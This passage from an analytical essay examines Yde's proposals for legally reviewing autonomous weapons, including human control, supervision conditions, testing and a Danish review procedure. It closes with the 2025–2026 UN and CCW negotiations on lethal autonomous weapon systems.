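The ICRC's position on precautions narrows this claim considerably. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an attacker from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If an ordinary weapon would let someone intervene to spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to choose it. Suppose a commander could destroy a radar with an operator-guided missile or with an unsupervised drone that is ten times as likely to hit a civilian vehicle. If both are available and would work, the commander should use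 the missile. If jamming rules out the missile and a piloted raid would probably kill the crew, there may be no feasible alternative to the drone, and Yde's argument has some merit.

Military advantage can't excuse every kind of error. Under the proportionality rule, an attacker may weigh expected incidental harm against the advantage of destroying the target, so a drone strike on a valuable radar could be lawful even if the blast may damage a neighbouring house. But under the rules on doubt, an attacker who isn't sure whether a vehicle is civilian can't resolve that question by citing the advantage of destroying it.

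Wood would count the misidentified civilians as incidental harm, which would let the attacker weigh many more errors against the advantage. But that fits badly with Yde's requirement that a weapon that sorts targets sort them well. The advantage must also come from the particular attack, not from the general usefulness of owning a weapon that works offline. Yde's claim therefore seems right for some attacks that have no feasible alternative, but not as a general reason to hold new technology to a lower standard.

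### Can anyone judge precautions before buying the weapon?

According to Yde, Farrant and Ford would leave precautions out of the weapons review. They regard precautions as a matter for the commander and the commander's legal adviser, who know the target, the surroundings and the other weapons available. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* similarly places the duties of distinction and proportionality on those who plan and decide on attacks, who must consider how the weapon is likely to behave when they choose it.

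Yde accepts this as a starting point but makes a partial exception. She wants reviewers to check whether an operator can really stop or change an attack after activation. She thinks it may also be relevant to examine how the designers have built in verification: how certain an identification must be, how many sources must confirm it, and how cautious the software's estimates of civilian harm are.

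Her exception is sensible because a commander receives the weapon with these features already built in. The commander decides when to stop an attack, but can't add a radio link to a weapon that lacks one. Likewise, if the manufacturer has set the weapon to fire at 80% confidence, a commander who thinks that too low for a particular town may be unable to raise it.

Farrant and Ford disagree with Yde less than it seems, because they discuss who must take precautions, while Yde discusses whether the equipment allows those people to take them. The ICRC supports both points. It wants weapons designed so that users can monitor and deactivate them, but it says these features alone do not fulfil the duty to take precautions.

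A weapon that did badly on these points could still pass review as conditionally lawful. Sanders and Copeland (2020) also support this approach in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If reviewers found that nobody could stop a weapon after launch, they could approve it only for attacks that meet Yde's two conditions.

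## What human control and limits on use does Yde require?

In her 2021 report, Yde argues that people must exercise enough control over each autonomous weapon to keep it within the rules on attack where they use it. She does not prescribe one form of control for all such weapons, but she thinks that for most attacks someone must still be able to step in after the weapon is active.

### Three kinds of control

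Yde takes her classification of human control from a 2020 report by Vincent Boulanin, Neil Davison and Netta Goussac, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC. People can control a weapon's settings, such as the types of target it may attack, how long it stays active and how large an area it may search. They can control the environment, for instance by keeping the weapon out of places with many civilians. They can also control the weapon directly during the attack, by approving the targets it selects or by watching and intervening if something goes wrong.

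Limits on time and area make the weapon less likely to encounter something its user did not foresee. Suppose civilian vehicles stray into a search area at random, on average one every two hours. If a drone searches for four hours, the chance that at least one appears is about 86%. If the commander cuts the search to 20 minutes, the chance falls to about 15%. Cutting the area to a quarter as well would lower it to about 4%, assuming that a smaller area attracts proportionately fewer vehicles.

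Unlike a limit on target types, these limits help even if the weapon is bad at recognising things. An instruction to attack only tanks is only as reliable as the weapon's ability to recognise a tank. Yde would therefore also let users demand a high degree of certainty before the weapon may attack.

### Why planning counts as control

Yde counts planning as a form of control, even though it ends before the weapon fires, because military staff decide at that stage whether to use the weapon, against which targets and under what conditions, and then program it accordingly. An officer who restricts a weapon to radars on an uninhabited island has probably done more to protect civilians than an operator who has two seconds to veto a strike in a town.

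Yde considers a plan valid only while its assumptions hold. In battle they seldom hold for long, so she wants some form of human control to last throughout most attacks. If planning were always enough, almost any weapon would be under human control, even a landmine, because somebody chose where to put it.

In some situations an operator must approve the final choice of target, and in others the operator need only watch the attack and intervene in problem cases that the planners have defined. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia apparently had no antenna, so its users could do neither. Any control they had came from its settings and from where they chose to use it.

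### When supervision works, and how it fails

Yde adopts three conditions for effective supervision from a 2019 ICRC document. The operator must have an adequate overview of the situation and enough time to consider what to do and then do it. The weapon must have an off switch or another device that lets the operator intervene effectively.

Even when the equipment works perfectly, the second condition can fail because the operator has too little time. Yde describes a test in which the decision has to be made so fast that a human cannot process the data behind the machine's choice. Supervising several weapons at once also reduces the time available for each decision. If one operator supervises eight drones and each proposes a target every 40 seconds, the operator has an average of five seconds per target. Yde suggests that reviewers test whether an operator can really supervise several weapons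 at once.

A badly designed interface can deprive the operator of the necessary overview. For example, a screen might show a close-up of a vehicle with the label "tank, 94%", but not the bus parked beside it. The operator could then confirm that the vehicle is a tank without knowing that the strike would kill the bus passengers. Yde wants reviewers to ask whether a weapon with such an interface should be approved and, if so, under what restrictions.

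The operator also loses control if the data link fails. A weapon that needs approval for each attack then holds its fire, while one that attacks unless somebody objects carries on. Yde mentions two technical remedies: a "reachback" mechanism, which forces the weapon to request permission or further instructions in particular situations, and a fail-safe, which makes it react to certain faults in a way that avoids or limits harm. An army may be reluctant to make holding fire the default, because the enemy could then stop the weapon from attacking by jamming the link. But if the attack was lawful only because someone was supervising it, losing the link removes the reason for allowing it to continue.

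An operator could meet all three of the ICRC's conditions and still approve every target out of habit. A good test would therefore slip some wrong targets in among the right ones and count how many the operator rejects.

### From weapons review to restrictions

Yde wants reviewers to identify the weapon's general needs for human control and to check that the devices for meeting those needs work. Reviewers cannot settle how much control each future attack will need, because that depends on the circumstances. They can also restrict the weapon's targets or where it is used, or require supervision.

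A system that cannot tell categories of people apart, and so needs an operator to approve each attack on them, no longer counts as autonomous in that role. Requiring approval helps only if the operator can see what the system cannot detect, and it adds very little if the operator sees only the system's own label.

A manufacturer's description may not reveal every weakness. If tests show that the recogniser keeps misjudging a certain type of object in certain situations, Yde would have the reviewers forbid its use in those situations or limit it to one kind of target.

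Under the Danish rules as Yde describes them, the procurement agency must tell the Ministry of Defence how it plans to communicate and enforce such restrictions. It must also record the restrictions in the armed forces' management system, where the units that use the weapon can see them. On her reading, Denmark may buy or use a weapon only if the review finds it lawful or conditionally lawful, whereas in Germany, Belgium and Norway the result is only advisory. But the Danish results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the restrictions are strict enough or whether anyone follows them.

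### Questions 4 and 5 of the checklist

Yde proposes seven questions for reviewing an autonomous weapon. Three could be asked about any weapon: whether a specific ban or restriction covers it, whether users can aim it at specific military objectives, and whether its effects on people or the environment are unlawful. Two others cover operational risks, such as hacking or camouflage that defeats the recognition system, and who is responsible for what. Questions 4 and 5 concern how work is divided between the machine and its operator.

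Question 4 applies to a system designed to select targets without human intervention. Reviewers must decide whether it can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions with sufficient reliability. They need to assess only the tasks the machine takes over, so a weapon that finds vehicles but leaves an officer to weigh civilian harm does not have to be able to weigh that harm itself.

Question 5 applies when people need to keep control during the attack. Reviewers must determine whether the system allows the right form and amount of control, whether the operator can effectively and reliably take over or stop it, and whether the interface supports meaningful interaction.

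Reviewers have to read the two answers together. A weapon that often confuses buses with troop carriers does badly on question 4, but it may still be usable if an operator has time to look at every vehicle and reject the buses. If the same weapon has to work without a link to the operator, it does badly on question 5 as well, and the reviewers would have to limit its use to places without buses.

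### Why the weapon has to be tested

Reviewers can't answer question 4 for a machine-learning system by reading its code. Yde quotes the legal writer Hughes, who compares this to an autopsy of a brain, which would reveal millions of neurons but none of the person's memories. Reviewers can see the system's inputs and outputs, so they have to learn how it behaves by testing it. Yde warns that most faults in such systems appear only in tests, and that if nobody tests for a fault, soldiers may discover it in a real operation.

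She sets no minimum number of tests and notes that any reliability figure carries statistical uncertainty. If a recogniser examines 300 civilian vehicles without mistaking any of them for a tank, and the trials are independent, the testers can be about 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. The earlier city example required a rate of 0.05%, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 6,000 trials without a mistake.

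Computer simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials, but it may leave out whatever causes errors on a real battlefield. For example, ten thousand flawless trials in clear weather are little evidence of how a weapon will perform in smoke. Yde therefore wants tests to resemble the conditions in which the armed forces intend to use the weapon, and expects that testers will often need to supplement simulation with physical trials, ideally in real-life conditions. She also wants reviewers to judge how the complete system performs and to consider testing the operator and the machine as a team.

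For weapons that keep learning after they enter service, Yde suggests continuous monitoring or, where that is technically impossible, tests at fixed intervals to find out whether they need a new review.

All this is expensive, and in her memo on the report Yde calls the growing demand for tests one of the most pressing problems for reviewers. She recommends that Denmark share the work with other states and the arms industry. Manufacturers know their products best and already test them. Yde also recommends that the state build up its own expertise, which seems sensible because manufacturers have an interest in a favourable result.

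### A separate Danish procedure

Denmark had two levels of weapons review when Yde wrote her report. Level 1 covered launchers, platforms and weapons designed only to be used against equipment, and was mostly a short desk exercise at an annual meeting. Level 2 covered weapons designed to directly affect people, and could include extensive tests.

An autonomous drone built to destroy tanks could therefore have started at level 1, although it might mistake a bus for a tank. Officials could move a weapon to level 2 if it proved more problematic than they had assumed, but only after somebody noticed the problem.

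Yde proposes a separate review procedure, possibly a third level, for every weapon that selects and engages targets without human intervention, however simple its decision process. Officials would not have to argue over whether a system was advanced enough to count as autonomous, and no system would escape scrutiny because of a narrow definition. Reviewers would know early that they needed technical experts and a testing plan, but they would not presume that the weapon was unlawful. Yde also suggests considering a standing committee, because Denmark assembled a new team for each review and so had trouble retaining what earlier teams had learned.

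The procedure would also cover AI that recommends targets or estimates civilian harm, when commanders base decisions about attacks on its output. Yde does not define such programs as autonomous weapons, because a person decides whether to attack. But the Danish rules already require a review of "means of warfare", which she reads as including these programs.

Including them is sensible because the conditions for effective supervision apply to them too. An officer with an hour to approve 100 suggested targets has 36 seconds for each. If the program doesn't show why it chose a building, the officer may be in no better position than the operator with the poor interface. A rule limited to weapons that fire by themselves would not address this problem.

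### Case by case, or a treaty with fixed limits?

Yde lets the reviewers and commanders decide which limits a weapon needs. Since 2021, the ICRC has called on states to write some of the limits into a treaty. Besides the ban on unpredictable weapons, it wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow the rest to target only objects that are military by nature, and only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. It would also limit how long, how widely and on what scale they operate, and require human supervisors who can intervene and switch them off in time.

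These restrictions closely match the three kinds of control in the 2020 report, so the disagreement is more about who should decide how much control is enough than about what control consists of.

The best argument for Yde's approach is that the same weapon can be harmless in one place and unlawful in another, so a fixed limit will sometimes forbid a lawful attack that is perhaps less harmful than the alternative. The ICRC's best argument is that case-by-case judgement relies on states reviewing their own weapons, which they do mostly in secret, if at all. A general ban on autonomous attacks against people is much harder for a state to avoid through interpretation.

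On weapons aimed at people, the ICRC has the stronger case for now. By Yde's account, few machines could tell fighters from civilians well enough to act alone, so a ban would rule out few lawful attacks. It would rule out more if machines became much better at this, and the ICRC would still want to keep it. For weapons aimed at objects, Yde's flexibility is more useful, because the risk varies so much between a warship at sea and a truck in a city. The approaches are also compatible, since a treaty could set minimum limits and national reviewers could add stricter ones for a particular weapon.

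### What states have agreed

By 2021, the states in the UN expert group broadly agreed that people must always control autonomous weapons, but they disagreed on what to call this control. Many spoke of "meaningful human control", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". Yde thought the exact meaning of both phrases was unclear, and that this was probably the main reason states could agree.

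The vagueness became a problem when the group tried to draft rules. Its later wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", combined both camps' terms. In September 2025, delegates debated what the phrase meant, according to *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation that follows the talks. At the same session, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations. A year later, Stop Killer Robots (2026), which campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70.

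The GGE on LAWS had a mandate to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus. Its December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. An AI that only recommends targets would fall outside this description because it doesn't engage them, so Yde's Danish procedure would apply more broadly.

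The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Geo News reports in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that the text defines these weapons and that nearly 130 countries accepted it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Yde had doubted that states could agree on a precise definition, so the agreement went further than she expected, though states can accept a definition more easily in a report than in a binding treaty.

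The report went to the November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty under which states have restricted weapons such as blinding lasers. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more negative view.

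Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates reportedly said behind closed doors. A clear majority supported the original proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol. During the final night, the protocol became "an instrument". At about two in the morning the text still mentioned negotiation and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and neither was in the text by half past three.

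The dropped wording would have committed states to negotiate the kind of rules the ICRC wants. The agreed mandate does not rule them out, but Russia, the United States or any other party can block them again in 2028. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. They could do so without Russia and the United States, but the treaty would not bind either country unless it joined.
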